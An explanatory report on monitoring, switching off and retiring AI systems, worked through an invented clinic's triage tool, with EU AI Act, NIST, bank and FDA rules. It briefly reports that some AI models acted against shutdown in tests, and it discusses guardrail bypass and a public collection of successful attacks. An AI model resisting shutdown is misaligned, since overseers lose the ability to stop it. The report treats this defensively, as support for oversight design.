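| Manage 4.1 | Input from users; errors, near misses and attacks | Results of repeated tests after deployment | Follow a plan for appeals, overrides, incidents and changes |

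These outcomes overlap but catch different failures. Measure 2.4 would show the clinic that the tool is ranking fewer messages as urgent. Measure 3.3 might reveal that patients are getting routine messages answered first by adding the word "chest". A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system works, since patients may not know that software ranked their messages. NIST therefore suggests measuring awareness as well.

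Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

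Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The system's part in the harm can be indirect, so a late diagnosis after a wrong ranking could count. In the 2024 text, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits after learning of the incident:

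- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, but it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first telling the authorities. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system too and to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident. Otherwise, the clinic's vendor would probably never hear of a late diagnosis. If the tool were a medical device, the device rules would govern reports of injuries, and Article 73 would require reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.

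The start date is less clear than the duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date both articles began to apply to high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law. But the main requirements Article 72 monitoring is supposed to check do not apply to those products until August 2028, so for now their providers would have little to check their systems against.

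The July amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both the model and the system. The Office can order the company to keep data and give access to the system, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

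### When to sound the alarm

The clinic has to decide how much worse the tool can get before someone acts. The tool misses so few cases that the count can rise by chance, even if the tool has not got worse.

The clinic receives about 1,000 urgent messages a week. If the tool misses 0.1% of them, the clinic should expect 8 misses in eight weeks, counted before the nurse's check. If the rate doubles to 0.2%, that rises to 16. But either rate could produce 12 misses in eight weeks by chance.

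For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count. If the expected number is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* events is

P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

Suppose the clinic sounds an alarm at 14 or more misses. Adding the probabilities for 0 to 13 and subtracting the total from 1 gives about 3% when *λ* is 8, and about 73% when *λ* is 16. The alarm therefore sounds falsely in about 3% of eight-week periods and catches a doubling in about 73% of them. Other choices give different results:

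| Period | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 9 misses | 2% | 41% |
| 8 weeks | 12 misses | 11% | 87% |
| 8 weeks | 14 misses | 3% | 73% |
| 8 weeks | 16 misses | 1% | 53% |
| 26 weeks | 36 misses | 4% | 99% |

With half a year of data, the clinic would almost certainly notice a doubling, but by then the tool would have missed about 26 extra messages. With four weeks of data, the clinic would fail to notice most doublings at the first check.

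With the eight-week period, a lower alarm threshold detects a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. An alarm at 14 would sound falsely about once in four and a half years. If the rate doubled at the start of a period, it would take 11 weeks on average to sound. An alarm at 12 would take about 9 weeks but would sound falsely about every 16 months. If investigating an alarm takes a doctor one day, the lower threshold looks worthwhile, since it would prevent about two missed messages each time the rate doubled. It would look less worthwhile if every alarm meant closing the message service.

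False alarms become more common the more measures the clinic monitors. With 20 independent measures, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm per period, about half of all periods would have at least one. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. The clinic could keep a sensitive alarm for missed urgent messages and set higher thresholds for measures such as response time.

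The alarm also compares the tool's miss rate with the rate the clinic accepted, which may differ from the tool's actual starting rate. A tool that began at 0.05% could double its miss rate and rarely set off the alarm. Patients would still be no worse off than the clinic had agreed to, but the clinic would have lost an early warning.

### Harms that are rare, late or invisible

The clinic learns of a miss only when someone finds it, but the example so far has assumed that it knows about every miss. Suppose the nurse catches 40% of the tool's misses and nobody discovers the rest. The clinic would then count about 3 misses in eight weeks, or about 6 if the tool's misses doubled. An alarm set at 7 counted misses would go off falsely about 4% of the time and catch the doubling only 46% of the time.

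The count can even stay the same when the tool gets worse. If the tool's miss rate doubles while fatigue lowers the nurse's catch rate from 40% to 20%, the nurse still finds about 3 misses in eight weeks, but the number that go uncaught rises from about 5 to about 13.

To avoid depending on the nurse, a doctor could reread a random sample of the messages that the tool ranked as routine. But if there are 9,000 of these a week and one is urgent, a doctor who rereads 900 a week will find an urgent one about every ten weeks. This sample could reveal a disastrous rise in the number of urgent messages ranked as routine, but not a doubling.

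Some outcomes also arrive too late. A patient whose message about weight loss waits too long may not get a cancer diagnosis for months. The clinic can get an earlier signal from the tool's inputs and outputs. If the tool normally ranks 10% of 10,000 weekly messages as urgent, a fall to 8% would stand out within a week, because chance rarely moves the figure by more than 0.6 percentage points. A doctor would then have to read some messages to find out whether the tool had become worse or patients had become healthier.

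Counting incidents is no use for harms as rare as a leak expected once in 30 years. The clinic would have to watch for things that could lead to a leak, such as former staff whose accounts still work, and practise responding to one. A single very serious event should also trigger a review, whatever the count. One patient with sepsis waiting overnight is consistent with the accepted miss rate, but the investigation might find a fault that the vendor could fix in an afternoon.

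### Attackers and the NIST proof

Attackers deliberately change a system's inputs and keep trying until something works. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating defences against them. Vassilev (2026), a senior scientist at NIST, had published the proof in May in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, in a paper titled *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Vassilev adapted the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

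An earlier version, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), sets out the argument. A policy blocks an infinite set of prompts, since anyone can lengthen a bad prompt by adding harmless text. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The first theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length.

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. A program could search through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some prompt, and then output that prompt.

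The search program can be short because it needs only the number *n*, which takes about log₂(*n*) bits, and some fixed instructions. If *n* is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits. Yet it would have output a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

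The theorem limits what a checker can prove. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompt will get past any fixed set of guardrails, but the appendix omits a step needed to reach that conclusion. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. The prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy already blocks. A filter can refuse a prompt without using any information about such programs. One that refused every prompt would stop every attack, so a general impossibility result would have to assume that the system also answers legitimate requests.

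The second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle, but it would be far too long for anyone to write or check.

Neither theorem provides information about a particular system, such as how often its filters fail, how long an attacker would need or whether the latest update helped. They also don't cover accidental errors like the clinic's missed messages.

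NIST's practical advice is sound even without the proof. It recommends that organisations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. The public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on commercial models, and this is better evidence for the advice than the theorems are.

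### How US bank regulators changed their advice

Banks have monitored statistical models for much longer than most organisations have used AI. US regulators set out their expectations in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
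| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year for each model | No fixed interval |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex methods only, without simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules |
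| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |
| Status | A statement of what supervisors expect | Not enforceable; a bank faces no criticism merely for departing from it |

Under SR 26-2, how closely a bank monitors a model depends on the model's "materiality", which is based on the model's purpose and the size of the decisions it affects. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

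The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden (OCC (2026)). Reviewing every model annually took time from the models that mattered most, but it also gave staff a regular chance to discover that they had misjudged a model's importance. Without a minimum interval, a bank that wrongly labels a model immaterial may take years to find out.

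The exclusion of generative AI is harder to defend. The regulators exclude these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", which is a good reason not to write detailed rules that would soon be out of date, but also a reason to review the models more often. The guidance covers a model that estimates the chance of default but not a chatbot that drafts the letter refusing the loan. Banks must work out suitable controls for excluded models under their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points to agents as a particular gap. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information on generative AI and agents.

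### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the device's software improves with new data, the manufacturer could have to apply again each time it retrains the software, or else not retrain it.

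In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, the plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol.

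If the clinic's tool were a medical device, the vendor might plan to retrain it twice a year on recent messages. The protocol could require each new version to make no errors on 3,000 new urgent messages and to perform no worse for any group of patients. If a version failed, the vendor would keep the old one. Extending the tool to children would fall outside this plan and need a new application.

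The plan makes the manufacturer set its criteria before seeing the results, but the manufacturer can still weaken the test by repeating it. A version with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-message test without a miss. If the manufacturer tried ten such versions, each on fresh messages, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the manufacturer to report them all.

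The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

### When the vendor changes the model

The clinic does not control its vendor's software or the general-purpose model that the software may use, and the vendor might not control that model either. An update by either the vendor or the model's developer can therefore reach the clinic under the same product name without anyone there knowing.

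*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested how such updates affect behaviour. Its first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% in March 2023 to 2% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March model had nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was good at the task. The result did not show that GPT-4 had become less capable, but the change would still have altered the behaviour of any product that relied on those answers.

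NIST recommends listing third-party models in the organisation's inventory, monitoring them independently and watching for warning signs such as irregular releases or thin documentation. SR 26-2 likewise calls for banks to monitor vendors' models even when they cannot see the code. The clinic could ask for a contract that gives it 30 days' notice of any change, the chance to test the new version first and the right to go back to the old one, though a small customer may not get these terms.

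If the clinic isn't notified of changes to the tool, it could run the same 200 stored messages through the tool every morning and check for changes in the rankings. Some models give slightly different answers each time, so the clinic would first have to learn how much the rankings normally vary. This test would show that the tool had changed, but not whether it had improved.

To find that out, the clinic could run both versions on the last four weeks of messages and have a doctor read only those on which they disagreed. Suppose the old version missed 4 urgent messages, and the new one catches 3 of those but misses 7 others, for a total of 8. With so few cases, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good, so the clinic should extend the comparison to a full year of messages before rejecting the update. The comparison would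 not find urgent messages that both versions missed, but those do not affect which version is better.

Staying on the old version is also risky, because the update may fix a weakness that attackers already know about and the vendor may eventually stop supporting the version the clinic tested. Following NIST's advice to keep updating guardrails makes this conflict more frequent, since every update makes the earlier test results less certain. The clinic could check small security fixes quickly on stored messages and save the full comparison for a new model. If the vendor changes the model before the clinic can test it, it is safest to treat the new version as unapproved and have nurses read messages in order of arrival until the clinic has the test results.

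## Switching a system off

A clinic that switches off its system can quickly go back to reading messages in order of arrival only if someone has planned for it. NIST covers this planning in two outcomes: Manage 2.4, which calls for the means and the people to stop a system whose performance departs from its intended use, and Govern 1.7, which calls for a procedure to retire a system safely.

### Four ways to stop

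Manage 2.4 uses "supersede, disengage, or deactivate", and the Playbook's commentary adds decommissioning. NIST explains superseding as bypassing but does not define the other terms. It also writes "deactivating/decommissioning" as if the two were the same. The four actions are worth distinguishing because some are much easier to reverse than others.

| Action | What happens | At the invented clinic |
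| --- | --- | --- |
| Superseding | The system runs, but something else overrides its output | A fixed rule puts every message containing "chest pain" at the top, whatever its rank |
| Disengaging | The system runs, but nobody uses its output | The tool still ranks messages, but nurses see them in order of arrival |
| Deactivating | The system, or part of it, stops running, temporarily or permanently | The clinic stops sending messages to the tool |
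| Decommissioning | The organisation retires the system for good and deals with its data, records and dependent systems | The clinic ends the contract, archives the rankings and closes the vendor's accounts |

Disengaging the tool is useful during an investigation, because a doctor can keep comparing its rankings with the nurses' decisions. Disengaging it would not be enough if it were leaking messages, because the leak would continue.

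### When to stop

NIST lists five circumstances in which an organisation may need to take one of these steps:

- The system reaches the end of its life. For example, the vendor stops supporting the version that the clinic tested.
- The risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance. The clinic finds that it is missing 30 urgent messages a year, against a limit of 20.
- Adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity. A second nurse would solve the problem, but the clinic cannot afford one.
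- The feasible mitigation falls short of legal or other standards. A new rule requires a nurse to read every message within an hour, and the clinic can only manage four hours.
- Monitoring detects an impending risk that nobody can treat in time. Attackers are using a flaw in the tool, and the vendor's repair is a week away.

The list leaves out departures from intended use, even though they are the subject of Manage 2.4. NIST points out that such departures do not always increase risk. If messages in Spanish reached the tool by mistake and it ranked them well, the clinic should find out why, but it would not have to stop using the tool. A tool can also work as intended and still be too dangerous.

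The framework itself is firmer than the Playbook. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), when a system's negative risk is unacceptable, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. Its examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm already happening, and catastrophic risks that are present. The last could apply to a dangerous model before release. But each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so a developer that wants to continue can decide that the risk is acceptable.

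*Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) collects the Playbook's advice on decommissioning. Under four of the Manage outcomes, the Playbook tells organisations to decommission systems or components that exceed their risk tolerance. If the clinic followed this literally, it would have to retire its tool permanently for missing 21 messages instead of 20. The more sensible advice under Manage 2.4 is to decommission components that cannot meet the criteria for redeployment. The clinic would then switch the tool off and retire it only if repairs failed.

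### A shutdown in order

Suppose the vendor updates the clinic's tool on a Monday night. By 11 o'clock on Tuesday, nurses have found three urgent messages near the bottom of the list, about as many as they normally find in eight weeks. The shutdown has eight steps, most of which appear among NIST's suggestions for Manage 2.4:

1. Threshold. The clinic decided before it began using the tool that three such messages in a week would be enough to stop it.
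2. Decision-maker. The senior nurse on duty orders the shutdown without asking the vendor or the manager who bought the tool. Only the medical director can order a restart.
3. Technical means. A setting in the clinic's own message system restores the order of arrival and cuts off the tool's access to messages. Some AI models have acted against shutdown in tests, so the switch should be outside the system's control.
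4. Fallback. Nurses read the messages themselves, with a simple word search to bring dangerous symptoms to the top.
5. Notice. The senior nurse tells the other nurses, the vendor and whoever runs the connected systems. The website warns patients that replies may be slow and asks them to phone if they feel worse.
6. Evidence. Before the vendor repairs anything, staff save the messages, the rankings, the version number and a timeline of what people did. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls this freezing the "decision footprint".
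7. Root cause. A doctor and the vendor work out why the tool missed the messages, and why nobody tested the update first.
8. Redeployment. A repaired version must rank the three missed messages correctly, miss none of 3,000 new urgent messages, and run for two weeks without nurses seeing its rankings.

The fallback needs the most preparation. The clinic receives about 2,000 messages on a working day, and 600 have arrived by 11 o'clock. Nurses start with the unread ones, because the faulty version has ranked them. The word search brings up any that mention chest pain, breathing or bleeding, and the nurses read the rest in order of arrival. They also reread messages they only skimmed that morning because the tool had ranked them low. New messages go through the same word search and join the end of the list. The evening texts go out as usual.

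Reading 2,000 messages at a minute each takes 33 hours, so five nurses reading for seven hours each can finish them. But suppose the clinic has moved one of the five to other work since it bought the tool, because low-ranked messages are quicker to check. The remaining four can read 1,680 messages, so 320 wait until Wednesday. If a tenth of those are urgent, 32 urgent messages wait overnight, minus any that the word search has caught. The earlier estimate that reading in order of arrival delays 200 urgent messages a year no longer applies. The clinic needs either a fifth nurse on call or a list of other work that can wait.

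### Shutdown, rollback or restriction

Even with five nurses, patients are less safe without a working tool. If the nurses read messages in order of arrival, about 200 urgent ones are delayed each year, or 100 if the evening texts catch half of them. The clinic misses 15 when the tool works as approved.

Suppose a milder fault only doubles the tool's misses. The clinic would miss 30 urgent messages a year, which is over its limit, but switching the tool off would more than triple that number. The figures below all include the evening texts.

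| Response to a doubled miss rate | Urgent messages delayed a year | Of which vague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep using the faulty version | 30 | 29 |
| Switch the tool off | 100 | 10 |
| Roll back to the previous version | 15 | 15 |
| Keep the faulty version, but have nurses read vague messages in order of arrival | 11 | 10 |

The last option, restricting the tool, works best here, but to choose it the clinic must know which messages the fault affects and be able to recognise them. Nobody knows that yet on Tuesday morning, so the senior nurse is right to switch off the whole tool. The clinic can restore part of it once a doctor has found the pattern.

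Rolling back to the previous version works if the update caused the fault, though the clinic loses any security fixes in the update. If the fault arose because patients started writing about a new illness, the old version may do no better.

The clinic's risk limit and its shutdown threshold should therefore be different numbers. If the clinic exceeds the limit, it has to respond in some way. Switching the tool off is the right response when the tool is doing worse than the fallback, or when it might be and nobody can tell. A better fallback, such as a web form kept ready to screen for dangerous symptoms, makes it safe to stop sooner because the clinic loses less in a shutdown.

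### Automatic thresholds and human judgement

The clinic could program its system to switch the tool off whenever nurses record three misses in a week. If nurses catch 40% of the tool's misses, they find an average of 0.4 a week when the tool works as approved. The chance of finding three or more in a week is then about 0.8%, so the rule would switch off a properly working tool about once every two and a half years. If the tool's miss rate rose from 0.1% to 2%, nurses would find about eight misses a week, and the rule would switch the tool off within a week 99% of the time.

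A false shutdown lasting a week would delay about two extra urgent messages. Leaving the tool running at a 2% miss rate would delay six urgent messages a week, compared with two under the fallback. The automatic rule looks worthwhile for a fault that serious.

Automatic rules also work at night, and a manager's objections cannot stop them. Their speed matters most for systems that act on their own. In Srivastava's hypothetical refund system, which handles 1,644 refunds a day, about 70 more refunds would go through if a person took an hour to respond to an alarm.

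But a rule responds only to what it measures, and a leak of patients' messages would not add to the count of misses. Someone who knew the rule could shut the tool down by sending a few urgent messages worded so that the tool would miss them. The rule would also switch the tool off on a day when half the nurses were ill, when a sensible person might leave it on.

The choice depends mainly on what happens after the stop. A refund can wait for a person to check it, so an automatic stop does little harm. A driverless car in fast traffic needs a safe way to pull over before anything cuts its power. The clinic could combine the two approaches by having an automatic alarm switch the tool off after 30 minutes unless the senior nurse overrides it. Staff could still stop the tool for reasons the rule does not cover.

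### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system among the provider, the deployer and the authorities.

| Who | When the duty or power arises | What the law provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider (Article 14) | When designing the system | People overseeing it must be able to override its output and interrupt it |
| Provider (Article 20) | On having reason to think that the system does not comply | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers |
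| Deployer (Article 26) | On having reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use |
| National authorities (Articles 79, 82 and 83) | After finding a risk or a breach | Require correction, and restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system if necessary |

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, but it does not oblige anyone to use it. For the clinic's tool, a safe state would be a list in order of arrival rather than an empty screen.

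According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider must act if its system is non-compliant, even if nobody has been harmed. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities. Withdrawing a system stops further sales, while recalling it means getting it back from customers or taking it out of service. If the clinic's vendor only withdrew its tool, the clinic could keep using it.

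Under the pre-July-amendment text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must suspend use without waiting for the provider to agree. The people they assign to oversight need the training and authority to do the job. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs.

Article 26 has no express exception for a deployer whose fallback is more dangerous than the faulty system. A clinic whose tool had doubled its misses might have to suspend it, even if that meant delaying 100 messages instead of 30. Its best defence would be to argue that a tool much safer than the alternative does not present a "risk" as the Act defines it. That definition comes from EU product law and covers only harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose, but no court has decided whether the defence would succeed.

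Authorities can intervene when companies do not. They can evaluate a system, require corrective action and, if the response is inadequate, provisionally restrict or prohibit the system (European Commission's *Article 79* summary). Under *Article 82*, an authority must also require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Persistent administrative failures, such as a missing registration, can also lead to a recall (European Commission's *Article 83* summary). For general-purpose models, the Commission holds the power and can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission's *Article 93*).

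The duties in Articles 20 and 26 start on the postponed dates for high-risk systems, so neither article's duties apply before December 2027. Until then, a deployer should make sure its contract allows it to suspend a system without a penalty.

### What makes stopping hard

Switching off one system may disrupt others that depend on it. Suppose the clinic's booking software offers a same-day appointment to anyone whose message the tool has ranked as urgent. With the tool off, no messages are ranked, so the software stops offering same-day appointments even though the software itself hasn't changed. NIST recommends working out these effects in advance, both for systems that provide the tool's input and for those that use its output.

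Staff may also have lost the skills they need. Frimpong suggests asking whether they could do the job competently today without the system. The concern goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which pointed out that automating routine work leaves people with less practice for when they have to take over. Frimpong applies this research to AI but does not measure how much skill people lose. The clinic could check its staff's skills by working without the tool one day a month, which would also test the fallback.

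Money can also discourage people from switching a system off. The vendor would lose $100,000 a year if the clinic cancelled, and the manager who chose the tool may not want to admit a mistake. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on policies and responsibilities, recommends separating the people who test a system from those who develop it, partly to counter the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing because of what one has already spent. It also recommends policies against market incentives that get in the way of risk management. These measures help only if the independent testers can stop the system themselves, because the manager can overrule a recommendation.

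### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off all users at once. The developer gives up that ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run, copy and alter the model without the developer. A recall could stop the developer from distributing the weights but could not erase the copies that other people already have.

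Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. When people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source. For a provider that still controls its system, the recital suggests tracking and reporting cases of misuse. It gives no example of what a provider could do about weights that people have already downloaded.

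Published weights give deployers more control. A clinic that runs its own copy of a model can keep the version it tested and switch it off without the vendor's help. The danger is that strangers could misuse some of a model's abilities. If a model might have such abilities, its developer could first offer access through its own service and publish the weights months later if no serious problem appeared. The developer could still shut the model down while people understood it least. But an absence of problems on the developer's service would be weak evidence about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so the developer would need separate tests to decide whether to publish.

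### Retiring a system and what it leaves behind

An organisation that decides not to redeploy a system still has to retire it properly. Under Govern 1.7, NIST warns against indiscriminately deleting models, because regulators or investigators may need them later. It suggests keeping retired models in the inventory for a set time, along with anything needed to understand or run them, such as past predictions and passwords. The organisation's policy for retiring systems should also cover users' concerns, dependent systems and the move to a replacement.

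Keeping everything also creates a risk, because the clinic's archive would contain patients' messages, which a thief could steal from a retired system as easily as from a live one. The clinic should therefore set a deletion date, limit who can open the archive, and close the tool's accounts on the live systems.

Even when an algorithm is retired carefully, some of its effects remain. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) use the title term for these lasting effects. They studied the grading of A-levels, school-leaving exams set by UK boards and taken in more than 160 countries. When the 2020 exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, teachers assessed their students and an algorithm adjusted the results. After worldwide protests that August, the exam boards dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' assessments.

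The researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, most of them twice. They found effects at three levels:

- The data and procedures that schools had put in place for the algorithm still shaped the revised grades.
- The episode changed how people related to one another.
- It affected individuals' mental wellbeing and how they made sense of what had happened to them.

One participant said of the algorithm that "its ghost [spirit] lived on in the revised output".

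The interviews are good evidence of what these people experienced, but not of how common such effects are. Prompts in the second round drew attention to the imprint, which may have influenced the answers. Some of the effects may have come from the loss of the exams, since any replacement would probably have relied on teachers' judgement.

Frimpong sorts what remains after a system is switched off into six kinds: damaged trust, responsibility nobody has taken on, lost skills, distorted data, procedures still written around the system, and unrepaired harm. At the clinic, the tool's "routine" labels might stay in patients' files. If the next vendor trained its product on those files, the new tool could learn the old one's mistakes. To prevent this, the clinic could mark every label the tool produced and have a doctor correct a sample before anyone reuses the data.

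Past decisions also need attention. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) found that in most cases where owners abandoned an algorithm after deployment, they did not reconsider the decisions it had influenced. Most also paid no compensation. For the clinic, reconsidering would mean rereading the messages ranked low during the fault and phoning any patient who might still need help.

Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system that includes reviewing incidents, giving people a way to challenge past decisions, and naming an officer responsible for the remaining risk. Frimpong acknowledges that an organisation following the checklist would produce evidence that others could use against it, while a competitor that keeps quiet would avoid that risk. Frimpong therefore wants large customers or regulators to require the checklist, with some legal protection for honest reports, as in aviation.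 The protection would have to be narrow, since a patient who lost a leg because of a missed message may need the same records to win compensation.

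## What happened when systems were suspended or withdrawn

Since 3 April 2026, US federal agencies have had to stop using any high-impact AI system that lacks a set of minimum safeguards. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, set this rule and gave agencies 365 days to comply. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, issued it in April 2025 to replace the Biden administration's M-24-10.

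### The comply-or-stop rule

M-25-21 counts AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. It lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control, medical diagnosis and the screening of job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A use can be high-impact even if a person checks every output.

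Agencies must apply seven practices to each high-impact use:

- test the system before deployment, in ways that reflect the results expected in real use;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the person accepting the risk signs;
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
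- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Most of these practices have counterparts in the NIST framework, but NIST lets the organisation decide whether to stop using a system. Under M-25-21, an agency that has not applied the practices "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

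The seven practices have two main exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must renew it every year. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices. M-24-10 had allowed agencies to request extensions of up to a year, but M-25-21 has no such provision.

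If the invented clinic belonged to a federal agency, its tool would probably count as high-impact initially, because assessing patients' risk is on the list of high-impact uses. The agency could argue that nurses read every message, so the ranking is not a principal basis for any decision or action. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report AI that prioritises incoming email as an everyday office use, unless it is high-impact. The same tool could therefore need all seven safeguards or none, depending on how an official describes it.

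### How many systems complied or stopped

The public figures leave most of the obvious questions unanswered.

| Question | What the public record contains by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| How many uses are high-impact? | 445 of about 3,600 in the 2025 inventory |
| How many comply? | No government-wide count |
| How many have waivers? | No total; reporters found one |
| How many have extensions? | None under M-25-21, though several agencies were late |
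| How many did agencies stop? | No total; reporters found a handful |

Even the size of the inventory is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and growth of 69%. Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130 uses in 2024, compared with Government Executive's 1,757, so Brookings probably used a later and fuller version of the 2024 inventory.

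Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This does not prove that the safeguards themselves were missing, because an agency can test a system and forget to report it. Agencies also had to submit these inventories in December 2025, over three months before the compliance deadline, so the figure does not measure how many systems met it.

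FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the best evidence of what happened in April. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The State Department had retired one high-impact use that was in a pilot. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short, but gave no number. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's only high-impact use had proper guardrails, although NASA's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

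The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not reply. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them. The rule requires the department to stop using the app if it lacks the safeguards, but the public could not tell from the inventory whether the app had them.

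Other agencies reclassified their systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system takes far less work than testing it, so the rule gives agencies a reason to try reclassification first.

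Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their high-risk label, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement, while eight had gained one. Part of the change came from a new definition. M-24-10 covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, but the newer definition requires the AI to be a principal basis for a decision, which excludes some tools that only influence it.

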